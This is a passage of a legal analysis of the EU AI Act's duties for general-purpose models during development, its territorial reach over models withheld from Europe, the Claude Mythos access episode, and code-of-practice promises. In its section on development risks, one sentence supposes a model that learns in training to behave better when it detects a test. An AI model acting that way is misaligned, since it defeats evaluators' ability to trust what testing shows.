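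The wording of the exclusion in Article 3(63) causes more trouble. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), a position paper about AI conferences, calls the research exceptions for general-purpose models vague and asks what research "before placing on the market" means. Developers use every model for development before they launch it, so the exclusion, taken literally, would mean that no model is a general-purpose AI model until its launch, and nobody would ever have to notify the Commission of a new one in advance. The words "sole purpose" in recital 97 narrow the exclusion slightly, but they do little for a model still in training, which has no other use yet.

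### Notification before training ends

Article 52(1) sets a two-week deadline for "the relevant provider", which can start as soon as "it becomes known" that a model will meet the condition for high-impact capabilities (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The summary in the European Commission's *Article 52* lists the compute threshold as one trigger.

Recital 112 explains why the notification period can start as soon as a provider knows that its model will pass the threshold. Training a large model takes a lot of planning, and companies allocate the computing power in advance, so they can know this before training ends (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*).

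Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate how much computation it will use in total before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be before the model exists. If the estimate is below that, the provider should keep monitoring its actual and expected use, because a change of plan could still take the model past the threshold.

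The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. A provider that wants to argue that its model will not be among the most advanced has to send far more. The Commission strongly advises including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and expected use of tools, in addition to benchmark results or forecasts.

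Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply, under the guidelines, from the moment the model met the condition, which could be in the middle of training. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine under Article 101, and the Commission can designate the model as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative once it becomes aware of the model.

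### Risks from development

Article 55(1)(b) requires a provider to assess and mitigate risks including those that "may stem from the development" of its model. This phrase describes where a risk comes from but doesn't say when the duty starts. Suppose someone stole a copy of the model during training, or the model learned, through a flaw in training, to behave better when it detects a test. Both would still be risks after launch, and the provider would have to deal with them then even if it had no duty to do so when they arose.

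Several duties in Article 53 likewise arise when a company markets a model but concern how it made the model. These include the technical documentation and the public training summary. A company has to consider the copyright policy earlier, before it collects the data, because the policy must provide for respecting rights holders' opt-outs and this can only be done during collection.

Under recital 114, providers should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and recital 115 extends cybersecurity to the whole lifecycle "if appropriate". The Act does not say when a lifecycle starts, so the Commission set the starting point in section 2.2 of its guidelines as the start of the large pre-training run, which may come after smaller experimental runs.

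According to the guidelines, providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. The section includes months of development in the period when these duties apply, but it doesn't mention Article 2(8).

### Three ways to fit the provisions together

A developer's lawyer would probably argue that no duties apply before launch. Article 52(1) applies to a "provider", and a company becomes a model's provider by placing the model on the market. Advance notification would then apply only to models already on the market whose further training will take them past 10^25 FLOP.

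This reading follows the definitions closely, but it gives odd results. Recital 112 is about planning the training of models in general, and nothing in it suggests that the legislature had only upgrades in mind. Most new models would also pass the threshold months before launch, so the two-week deadline would expire before the company had to notify.

On the broadest reading, all the systemic-risk duties begin during training. The guidelines partly support this, because they state that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets the condition for systemic risk and do not add that the model must be on the market. But if this applied to new models, Article 2(8) would exclude very little of the work on the largest ones, and non-binding guidelines cannot narrow an article. Recital 97 also ties the model duties to market placement. The Commission may have been thinking only of companies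 that were already providers when it wrote the guidelines.

The more plausible reading is that the duties cover a model's development only if the developer has placed the model on the market or is going to. Such a developer must submit a notification before launch. Its other duties, including those about how the model was trained, apply from launch. The European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines at least partly fit this reading. One passage says that providers must notify "when developing a model with systemic risk", and another limits this to models "to be placed on the EU market".

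The Act also uses the word "provider" for companies that have not launched yet, since Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint its representative *before* placing the model on the market. Notification also interferes very little with research. The developer reports a number and a method and can then train whatever it likes, so one can argue that the Act isn't regulating the "activity" that Article 2(8) protects.

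A developer that refused to notify the Commission before launch would have a respectable case, for two reasons. First, the Act's rules on testing AI systems refer to "providers or prospective providers", so the legislature had a term for companies that have not launched yet and did not use it in Article 52. Second, Article 2(8) makes an express exception for real-world testing but none for notification. Relying on this case would be unwise if the launch was going ahead, because the Commission could then pursue the company for notifying late.

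This reading makes the duty depend on the developer's plans, and the Act doesn't specify how firm they must be. Some companies will decide on a release only after testing. The guidelines cover how likely the model is to pass the threshold, but not how likely it is to be launched. I suspect the Commission expects companies to notify it unless they have ruled out an EU release, but no text sets out this rule.

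It is also unclear what happens to a provider that does all its risk assessment in the last month before launch. On the middle reading, the company owed no assessment earlier. Under the guidelines, it should have been assessing risks since pre-training began. Whether the Commission could penalise the gap after launch is an open question. (Signatories of the code have promised certain steps before release, which makes this less of a problem for them.)

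### When is a new version the same model?

The lifecycle concept matters most for companies that already sell a model in the EU, because the European Commission counts everything they develop from the same pre-training run as the same model. This applies both before and after launch, including when someone else does the work on the provider's behalf. Quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, count as the same model. So do fine-tuned versions, but a version from a separate large pre-training run is a new model.

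Suppose a company sells a systemic-risk model in the EU and then spends six months training a much more capable version from the same base, which it tests internally. On the Commission's reading, the new version counts as the same model, which is already on the market. Neither exclusion applies, because both end once a model is placed on the market. The company must therefore keep the documentation up to date and cover the unreleased version in its risk assessment and cybersecurity measures.

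Notification works the same way. If the model on sale took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and the company plans another 3 × 10^24 for an internal version, the total will be 1.1 × 10^25. The company is undoubtedly a provider in this case, and it has to notify within two weeks of knowing that training will reach this total.

The guidelines set no limit on how far a provider can change its own model before it becomes a new one. A company could use more computation for later training than for pre-training and still have the same model. As a rough test, though, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If that company cannot know or estimate the original figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3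 × 10^24.

So the same training can count as creating a new model when another company does it, but not when the original provider does. The Commission explains that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else will change the systemic risk. That seems a fair reason for treating the two cases differently, because a provider knows what it is doing to its own model.

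Recital 97 provides a textual argument against the Commission, however. Under the recital, models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", and this is not limited to modifications by outsiders. A company with a powerful internal version could argue that this version is a new model, which both exclusions protect because it has not been marketed yet. The Commission's approach is more practical, since otherwise a provider would need new documents and possibly a new notification for every routine update. But it rests on the guidelines, and the recitals on lifecycle support it only in general terms.

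The approach can also help companies. If a version trained in 2026 counts as the same model as one that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, it seems to get the older model's two extra years to comply.

The guidelines list distillation and the merging of weights among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, but they don't work through any cases. In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. The smaller model looks like a new model if it had its own large pre-training run, but like the same model if the company made it by shrinking and retraining the larger one. If a company merges the weights of models from two pre-training runs, the guidelines don't specify which model the result continues. They also don't specify when extra pre-training on a large new dataset becomes a new foundational run.

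### Testing in real-world conditions

Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions". That sentence does not specify whether this covers testing of systems, models or both, although the first sentence of Article 2(8) covers both.

"Testing in real-world conditions" probably means testing AI systems, not models. Article 3(57) of the Act, as reproduced by Eduverse, defines it as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The detailed rules also concern systems. Article 60 allows tests of high-risk systems, and the European Union widened it in July 2026 to cover more products, such as those under its rules on medical devices. The new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of high-risk systems in some further sectors. Article 57 sets up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies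 develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. None of these articles has a procedure for testing a model by itself.

*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* argues that the Act uses "system" and "model" inconsistently in its research exceptions, and this is a good example. In practice the distinction may not matter much, because a developer that wants to test a model outside the laboratory nearly always has to build it into a system first, such as an agent that operates a web browser.

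A company that loses the exclusion has duties for its model only if it has placed the model on the market. Under Article 3(57), real-world testing that meets all the conditions of Article 57 or 60 does not count as placing the AI system on the market or putting it into service. Recital 97 therefore gives no reason to treat the model inside a system tested this way as placed on the market either.

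Few tests of frontier models qualify for this protection, because Article 60 is for high-risk systems and an ordinary coding agent isn't one. A sandbox is a more realistic option. Since July 2026 the AI Office has been allowed to set one up at EU level for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it isn't required to.

Outside a sandbox, a trial with users in the EU is riskier for the developer. If a company gives a new agent to 300 outside testers in Germany for three months, it could argue that it has not put the agent into service, because that means supplying a system for its intended purpose and the company supplied the agent only for testing. This defence is weak, because the definition of real-world testing also refers to testing a system "for its intended purpose". If the trial counts as putting the agent into service, or as commercial supply, all the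 model duties could begin months before the planned launch.

Tests by the company's own staff on the open internet are harder to classify. The tests run under real conditions, but nobody outside the company has received anything. Even if Article 2(8) does not exclude them from the Act, it is difficult to find a duty in Chapter V that applies to them.

### A run of 5 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a Californian company plans a new model, unrelated to its earlier ones, and hopes to sell it in the EU in autumn 2027. Pre-training will take 100 days at a steady 5 × 10^23 operations a day.

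- 11 January 2027: the company finishes its estimate of 5.0 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. On the Commission's reading, the two weeks start now. The company may already have had a rough budget in the autumn, and the Act doesn't specify whether that would have been enough to "know".
- 25 January: this is the last day to notify. The company sends the figure and its method, together with any argument that the model will not be among the most advanced. If no duties apply before launch, it owes nothing yet.
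- 1 February: the run starts, and so does the model's lifecycle under the guidelines. The run passes 10^23 operations, the rough mark of a general-purpose model, in less than five hours. The guidelines call for continuous risk assessment from here on, but Article 2(8) very probably means that the company does not owe it yet.
- 21 February: the run passes 10^25. A company that had not seen this coming would have until 7 March to notify. If the Commission has rejected a challenge to the classification, the guidelines date the systemic-risk duties from today, with 80 days of training left. Article 2(8) conflicts most directly with the guidelines at this point.
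- 12 May: the run ends, and nearly five months of post-training and internal testing follow. This is the kind of work that Article 2(8) protects, provided that staff are testing the model. If they start to rely on it for their ordinary jobs, the company may have put a system into service.

If the company releases the model on 4 October by opening an API to European customers, it must have appointed its EU representative before that day. From 4 October it must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, with no transition period. Its documentation must cover the training since February, and its risk assessment must include risks from development. If the company did no risk assessment between February and September, it must do one at release, but the Act does not settle whether the earlier omission is itself a breach.

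**The company abandons the model.** Suppose instead that on 4 October the company decides the model is too dangerous to sell and shelves it. It never placed the model on the market, so on the middle reading it doesn't have to publish a training summary, evaluate the model or assess its risks. The notification was still due in January, because the company intended to sell the model then. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines explain how to withdraw a notification when a launch is cancelled, so presumably the company would write to the AI Office.

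If the company had never notified the Commission, the Commission would have trouble fining it, because Article 101 allows fines on providers of general-purpose AI models and the company never became this model's provider in the ordinary sense. A company that abandons a model without notifying the Commission may therefore face no legal consequences under Chapter V, even if the model was the most capable in the world during testing.

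If a company shelves a model before release, someone could still steal the weights from its servers and use them to do harm. The cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) most likely never began to apply to those weights. The guidelines would extend protection over the model's whole lifecycle, but they do not define when that lifecycle ends if the developer has stopped working on the model without deleting it.

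The company might also fine-tune the shelved weights in 2028 and sell the result in the EU. It would then be selling the model it started training in February 2027, and would need documentation of that run. If it instead used the shelved model to train a smaller one for sale, its duties for the shelved model would depend on how the Commission treats distillation. If the Commission regards the smaller model as a later stage of the shelved one, the sale would place both on the market, even though the company thought the shelved model too dangerous to release.

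## Does the Act cover a model withheld from Europe whose effects are felt there?

Harm in Europe does not by itself bring a withheld model under Chapter V. If a developer sells a systemic-risk model in the United States and Japan but keeps it out of the EU, it probably has no obligations under that chapter, even if somebody uses the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. This changes if a customer brings the model into Europe, which can happen fairly easily because many customers for the most capable models are multinationals.

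Article 2(1) lists whom the Act covers. The July 2026 amendment did not change this list, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows by setting the old and new wording side by side. Three of its seven points could matter for a withheld model:

- Point (a) covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market "in the Union", wherever the provider is established.
- Point (c) covers providers and deployers of AI *systems* that are established or located outside the EU, if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".
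- Point (g) covers "affected persons that are located in the Union".

Point (g) does little to help the hospital. It lets people in the EU rely on the rights the Act gives them, such as the right to complain to a national authority, but puts no duties on a developer. Point (a) applies only if there is a supply on the EU market. Only point (c) can apply without such a supply, and it does not mention models.

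### What the output rule is for

The European Commission's *Recital 22* explains point (c) with an outsourcing case. A company in the EU hires a company abroad for work that involves a high-risk AI system. The foreign company runs the system on data sent from the EU and returns the output. Nobody has marketed the system, put it into service or used it in the EU, so without point (c) the European company could avoid the Act by sending the work abroad.

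*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of how organisations in four African countries can prepare for the Act, gives similar examples, such as a risk score produced in Lagos for an EU lender and a recruitment ranking produced in Johannesburg for an EU employer. In each case, someone in Europe wants the output and acts on it.

The recital is narrower than the article. It extends the Act to foreign systems only "to the extent" that their output is *intended* to be used in the EU, whereas the article requires only that the output *is* used there. The recital may still help to interpret "used", which is not very clear. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* finds no detailed test for the term in the Act and little official guidance on cases such as incidental access or a dashboard shared across a corporate group.

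The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) address part of the question. They cover Article 50, which includes duties to label deepfakes and to tell people they are talking to a machine. If a foreign provider has not supplied its system in the EU, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" there should not by itself trigger its duties. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that its content will be used in the EU, for example because it posts a deepfake on the open internet, but not if the content arrives through channels it could neither foresee nor control. This is close to the recital's test of intention, although the guidelines are not binding and concern only transparency.

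A human reviewer between the system and the European recipient doesn't clearly change the result. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on ways to avoid the Act, suggests that a firm could insert a human decision-maker and dispute whether an AI system produced the output used in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* says output may still be "used" if it informs a person's decision. This view seems better, because Article 3(1) counts recommendations as output, and a recommendation normally goes to a person who decides what to do with it.

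### Is an attack on a European target output "used" there?

*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS, says it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack software there. The note discusses a model that its developer had withheld from general release.

Suppose a criminal outside the EU reaches a withheld model through a coding agent and has it write the program that locks the Lyon hospital's records. There is a reasonable argument that the output is used in the EU. The program is "content", which the Act lists as a kind of output, and it runs on a computer in Lyon. The criminal intends it to be used there, so the test in recital 22 is also met. Besides preventing circumvention, the recital aims to ensure "effective protection of natural persons located in the Union", who include the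 hospital's patients.

The argument against coverage seems stronger. People normally "use" output by doing something with it, whereas the program only harms the hospital. The criminal does use it, but from abroad. If every effect counted as use, the Act would cover any system in the world whose effects reach Europe, and the legislature could have written "effects" if it had meant that.

Even on the broad reading, the rule applies most naturally to the criminal, who becomes a deployer by using the system under his own authority. Applying it to him achieves little, since hacking a hospital is already a crime. The developer can argue that the use was unauthorised because it had blocked European access and prohibited hacking. It would find it harder to call the use unforeseeable if it had published tests showing how well the model breaks into networks. But the transparency guidelines list "unauthorised"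 as an alternative to "unforeseeable", so if the same approach applies here, the developer would need to show only one of them.

The Act fits attacks by foreign states even less well. Article 2(3) excludes systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. A break-in by a foreign intelligence service could therefore fall outside the Act even if it counted as "use" in the EU.

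A more basic problem with relying on point (c) is that, even if the Commission won all these arguments, it would bring only the coding agent, a *system*, within the Act. The duties in Chapter V depend on placing the *model* on the EU market. The integration rule in recital 97 can't link the two here, because it applies when a company markets its system or puts it into service, and point (c) exists for systems that nobody has marketed or put into service in the EU. CMS asked about bringing in a model, and on the wording of Article 2 the answer is no.

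Point (c) shows that the Act sometimes uses "provider" loosely. If a company became a provider only by supplying something in the EU, point (a) would already cover almost every provider that point (c) mentions. This gives some support to the view that a developer can be a "provider" for notification purposes before it launches a model. But it doesn't show that the Act covers a model that will never be launched in Europe, because point (a) separately requires the model to be placed on the EU market.

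### When another company brings the model in

A model can be sold in Europe as part of someone else's product even if its developer avoids Europe. The European Commission (2025) covers this in section 3.1.3 of its guidelines on general-purpose AI models.

Suppose a Californian developer supplies a model to a software company in Seoul, which builds it into a design tool and sells the tool in Spain. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the tool is on sale there. Its stated reason is that all general-purpose AI models used in the EU should comply with the Act. Who then has to comply depends on what the developer did about Europe:

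- If the developer did not exclude the EU, it is the provider of the model and owes the model duties, although it has never dealt with a European customer.
- If it excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company in Seoul becomes the provider of the model, in addition to being the provider of the design tool.

The first result is a fair reading of Article 3(10), because a developer that lets its customers sell anywhere has arguably supplied the model for distribution in Europe.

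The second result has less support in the text of the Act. Under Article 3(3), a provider is somebody who develops a model or has it developed, and the company in Seoul did neither. It counts as the provider without modifying the model, although elsewhere in the same guidelines a customer becomes a model's provider only by substantially modifying it. If the company contested its duties, a court might conclude that the model was on the EU market but had no provider.

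It would also have trouble complying, because for a systemic-risk model it would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen and secure servers it doesn't control. In practice, the rule mainly discourages companies from bringing such models into Europe. That may be enough for the Commission, but it leaves no one who is both responsible for the model and able to assess it.

The guidelines don't specify what a clear exclusion looks like, but it has to cover distribution and use in the EU, expressly including building the model into systems intended for the EU. A licence that bars European companies but allows foreign ones to serve European users would therefore probably fail. A contractual ban backed by blocking connections from the EU looks much safer. A developer that has such a ban but keeps billing a customer whose users it knows are European would struggle to call the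 exclusion unequivocal.

The developer can easily protect itself this way, because a clause in a contract moves the duties to its customer. This isn't quite a loophole, because the developer gives up European revenue and the Act was written for companies that want that revenue.

### Customers with offices in the EU

A more common problem arises when a customer buys access to a model for its own use and has staff in both the US and the EU. Suppose a New York bank with engineers in Frankfurt buys access to a withheld model. The Blue Guide, as Pistillo quotes it in a footnote, treats a supply as making a product available on the EU market only when the product is "intended for end use on the Union market". This suggests that where the developer and the bank meant the model to be used matters much more than where they signed the contract.

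If the contract covers all the bank's staff and the engineers in Frankfurt log in, the developer has most likely supplied the model for use on the EU market. Even a few engineers could make the developer a provider, with all the duties in Chapter V.

If the contract covers only staff in the United States and the developer blocks European connections, the developer has not supplied the model in the EU. This holds even if an engineer in Frankfurt gets in through a colleague's account, because the developer did not make the model available to him. If staff in New York use the model and send only the results to Frankfurt, the output is used in the EU and point (c) may apply to the system, but nobody has supplied the model in the EU.

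The contract may not mention location. Under the guidelines, a developer whose model reaches the EU inside another company's product is the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU. If the Commission took the same approach to companies that use the model themselves, the omission would count against the developer. The guidelines don't extend the rule to those companies, but a careful developer would put a location clause in the contract.

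One example in the European Commission's guidelines could extend coverage much further, though probably only through an accident of drafting. It describes a model used for essential internal processes but doesn't specify whose processes. Read literally, it would cover an American cloud company that uses somebody else's withheld model to keep running a service it sells in Europe. However, the example comes from recital 97, which concerns a company using its "own model", and Article 3(10) still requires a supply for use on the EU market.

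### The effects doctrine

EU competition law applies to some conduct abroad because of its effects in Europe, and one could argue that the AI Act should too.

In *Gencor* (1999), the court now called the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block a merger between two South African platinum businesses. It held that international law allows the EU to apply its merger rules when a merger will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted the same test for abuse of a dominant position. Part of that case concerned Intel's deals with the computer maker Lenovo over chips for delivery in China. The Court considered Intel's strategy as a whole rather than each deal separately, and held that probable effects were enough.

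Chapter V also concerns effects, since the definition of systemic risk includes a "significant impact on the Union market". A model able to support large cyberattacks arguably has foreseeable and substantial effects in Europe wherever its developer sells it. Those effects are less obviously immediate, because a criminal has to decide to carry out the attack.

But the doctrine concerns what international law permits the EU to regulate, while the EU's legislation determines what it has regulated. The court in *Gencor* addressed these questions separately. It first found that the merger fell under the Merger Regulation, whose thresholds depended on the companies' turnover, not on where they were established or produced their goods. It then asked whether applying the regulation was compatible with international law. The treaty rules on cartels and dominance likewise refer to competition within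 the internal market, so a court that looks at effects there is applying the text of those rules.

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act refers to placing a model on the market. The legislature used impact on the EU market to define systemic risk but not to define who is covered, and a court can't widen the Act's coverage by borrowing a test from competition law, least of all to support a fine. The legislature also knew how to write broader rules, as it did in the GDPR, which applies to some companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the draft AI Act had less reach abroad than the GDPR.

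The doctrine could still help the Commission defend a broad reading of an ambiguous phrase. If the Commission argued that output which does damage in Lyon is "used in the Union", and the developer objected that this reading would exceed the EU's jurisdiction under international law, *Gencor* and *Intel* would be a good reply. But the phrase applies to AI systems, and the two cases would not extend it to models.

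### Claude Mythos in Europe

These questions became practical on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it publicly but gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, an effort to repair vulnerabilities before attackers could find them. ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and Google among the first companies given access.

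Outside testing also supported the concern about Mythos. CMS reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos was also the only model to have completed the whole attack.

European authorities had little part in the launch. According to Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, Anthropic's 12 closest launch partners all had their headquarters in the United States. Of the eight European national cyber agencies Politico asked about the model, only Germany's was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, although the British institute already had.

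On 17 April the Commission confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about its models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. The Reuters report *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier on "an obligation to assess and mitigate risks" from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (Mobile World Live, 2026) repeats the remark and credits Reuters, so it doesn't report a second statement.

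The obligation Regnier described was one that Anthropic had accepted by signing the code of practice. He began the sentence with "In this framework", and according to Landauro he had just said that Anthropic was committed to the code. He did not state that the Act itself applied to Mythos, although out of context his sentence sounds like a claim that the Act covers withheld models.

On 4 May, the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed at a European Parliament hearing on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to the model. Anthropic had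 declined to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in cyber defences. Its executive George Osborne, a former British finance minister, made the offer in a letter, and the company started contacting member states. Politico reported the talks on 11 May. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* contrasts this with Anthropic's decision and mentions White House concerns about sharing Mythos more widely, so the decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's.

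Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to negotiate, and by 1 June Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) describes this as the first expansion of access outside the United States and the United Kingdom. An ENISA spokesperson told Dubois and Murgia that "the conditions are still being agreed". According to *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026), the Commission said there had been several productive meetings. *EU sources* (Il Sole 24 Ore) reported that ENISA would be entrusted with the model. ICTbusiness reported that in the same week Anthropic extended access to another 150 companies in 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

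Anthropic then halted access to its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in mid-June (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 13 June 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, attributes the shutdown to a US export order. Some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version, but ENISA lost access. Access to Mythos 5 began to return at the end of June, starting with certain US organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026).

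ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing the model, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and added that ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) measures the three months from the model's release to selected partners. ENISA does not yet have access to version 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

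### How the readings apply to Mythos

Under the articles, the result for the April launch depends on where Anthropic allowed its partners to use the model, not on their American headquarters. If Anthropic's terms let engineers in Dublin or Munich use Mythos Preview, Anthropic probably placed it on the EU market that month and had to meet the duties in Chapter V, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. If the terms kept all use outside the EU, Anthropic had no duties for the model under point (a).

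CMS suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research, testing and development before market placement. This seems doubtful, because the partners were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software, not to test Mythos itself. The exclusion would also be of little use to Anthropic. If no partner could use the model in the EU, Anthropic doesn't need the exclusion. If a partner could, the exclusion would have ended once Anthropic supplied the model in the course of business.

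The guidelines' example about internal processes would extend the Act much further if it covered internal use by a provider's customers. Amazon's cloud business and Apple sell to Europeans, so if Mythos had been essential to providing their services, their use of it would have placed the model on the EU market wherever their engineers worked. Regnier's reliance on the code suggests that the Commission was not ready to argue this, though a remark at a press briefing is weak evidence of a legal position.

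The output rule fits the defensive work better than it fits an attack. A partner that sends European customers a software fix written by Mythos intends the output to be used in the EU, and may well be a deployer under Article 2(1)(c). But repairing software is not in itself a high-risk use, and the rule imposes no duties on Anthropic for the *model*. The effects doctrine doesn't either, however much damage Mythos could do in Europe.

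Sioli told the Parliament that Anthropic would be subject to the AI Office's jurisdiction from 2 August in order to operate in the EU. That is true of Anthropic as a company that sells other Claude models there, but the duties attach to each model separately, so it doesn't make Anthropic the provider of every model it owns. Under the Commission's approach, however, if Anthropic developed Mythos from the same large pre-training run as a Claude model already on sale in the EU, the two count as one model and the duties already covered Mythos in April.

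The June expansion made it harder to argue that Mythos was not on the EU market. If any of the 150 companies received access for use in a member state, Anthropic had supplied the model there, even though it chose its customers carefully and required good security.

Anthropic may have placed Mythos 5 on the EU market by giving ENISA access to it. The agency is in Greece, and Anthropic has undoubtedly made the model available to it. Article 3(10) covers free supply, but only "in the course of a commercial activity". If ENISA only examines what the model can do, the arrangement is more like an inspection than a sale. If it uses Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in European networks, it is doing what Anthropic's commercial partners do, and the argument that Anthropic has placed the model on the market becomes fairly strong. The Commission would then be in the awkward position of having brought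 Mythos 5 under Chapter V by asking for access to it. On the Commission's view of what counts as the same model, the duties would also apply to version 5.1, which ENISA cannot yet use, unless Anthropic built that version from a new pre-training run.

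## What do signatories of the code of practice promise for unreleased models?

Signatories of the code of practice promise to evaluate their most capable models during development, to protect the weights from theft, and to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. As worded, several of these promises apply before anyone outside the company has received the model. But signing the code doesn't make them legal duties for a model that the Act does not cover, and under the code the AI Office receives little information about a model until the company releases it.

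### The code's legal status

Article 56 provides for voluntary codes of practice. Under Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code is adequate. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the Commission had confirmed the code as an official compliance tool.

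Following an adequate code helps a provider show that it meets its duties, but does not create a presumption that it does. In its guidelines, the European Commission reserves that presumption for providers that follow harmonised standards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". In principle, a signatory could therefore keep every promise and still breach Article 55.

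The Commission can also give a code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act. This would not obviously help with unreleased models, because an implementing act sets out how to apply a law and can't widen the law's scope.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

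xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Its promises about unreleased models are the same as Google's, but it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Bertuzzi reported that Meta declined to sign any of the code. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either. All of these companies have duties under Article 55 for any systemic-risk model they supply in the EU. For their other models, Meta and the Chinese developers have promised nothing under the code. Pistillo notes that Meta's own safety framework defines internal deployment, but that framework is company policy.

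The signing process is fairly simple. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, any provider "or potential future provider" can sign through someone authorised to bind the company. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and if the text changes, the AI Office will invite it to sign the new version.

The code also lets each signatory write its own safety framework, and Kwon and Casper point out that signatories have discretion over how they implement the measures. When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it described the required frameworks as building on its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Google was less enthusiastic in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, warning that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. The concern about trade secrets is greatest for models still in development.

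### What triggers each promise

The chapter's measures start at different times, and some of those that mention internal use apply only once the company releases the model.

| Provision | Content | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (a) | Manage risk over the whole lifecycle | Development, but a recital contains no promise of its own |
| Measure 1.1 | Adopt a safety framework | Notification to the Commission or planned market placement, whichever deadline is earlier |
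| Measure 1.2 | Run lighter evaluations at points chosen by the company | Development |
| Measure 1.2 | Carry out a full risk assessment | Market placement, and later material changes |
| Measure 4.2 | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Development, use or market placement |
| Commitment 6 | Protect the weights | Development |
| Measures 7.1 and 7.3 | Report on the model, including its use in developing others | Market placement |
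| Appendix 1.3 | Treat the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk | None of its own; it applies whenever the company identifies risks |

In recital (a), signatories recognise that providers should manage risks during development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". This is the chapter's most direct statement that risk management starts before release. But the wording suggests that the model is eventually placed on the market, so the recital is weaker support for covering models that never are.

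### Evaluations during development

Under Measure 1.2, signatories promise to assess risks continuously "along the entire model lifecycle". During development, this mainly means lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet the chapter's standards for rigorous testing. Each signatory runs them at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework, such as a certain amount of training compute, the end of a training stage, or wider access for users. A signatory could choose to test a model before giving all its staff access, but the measure doesn't require this.

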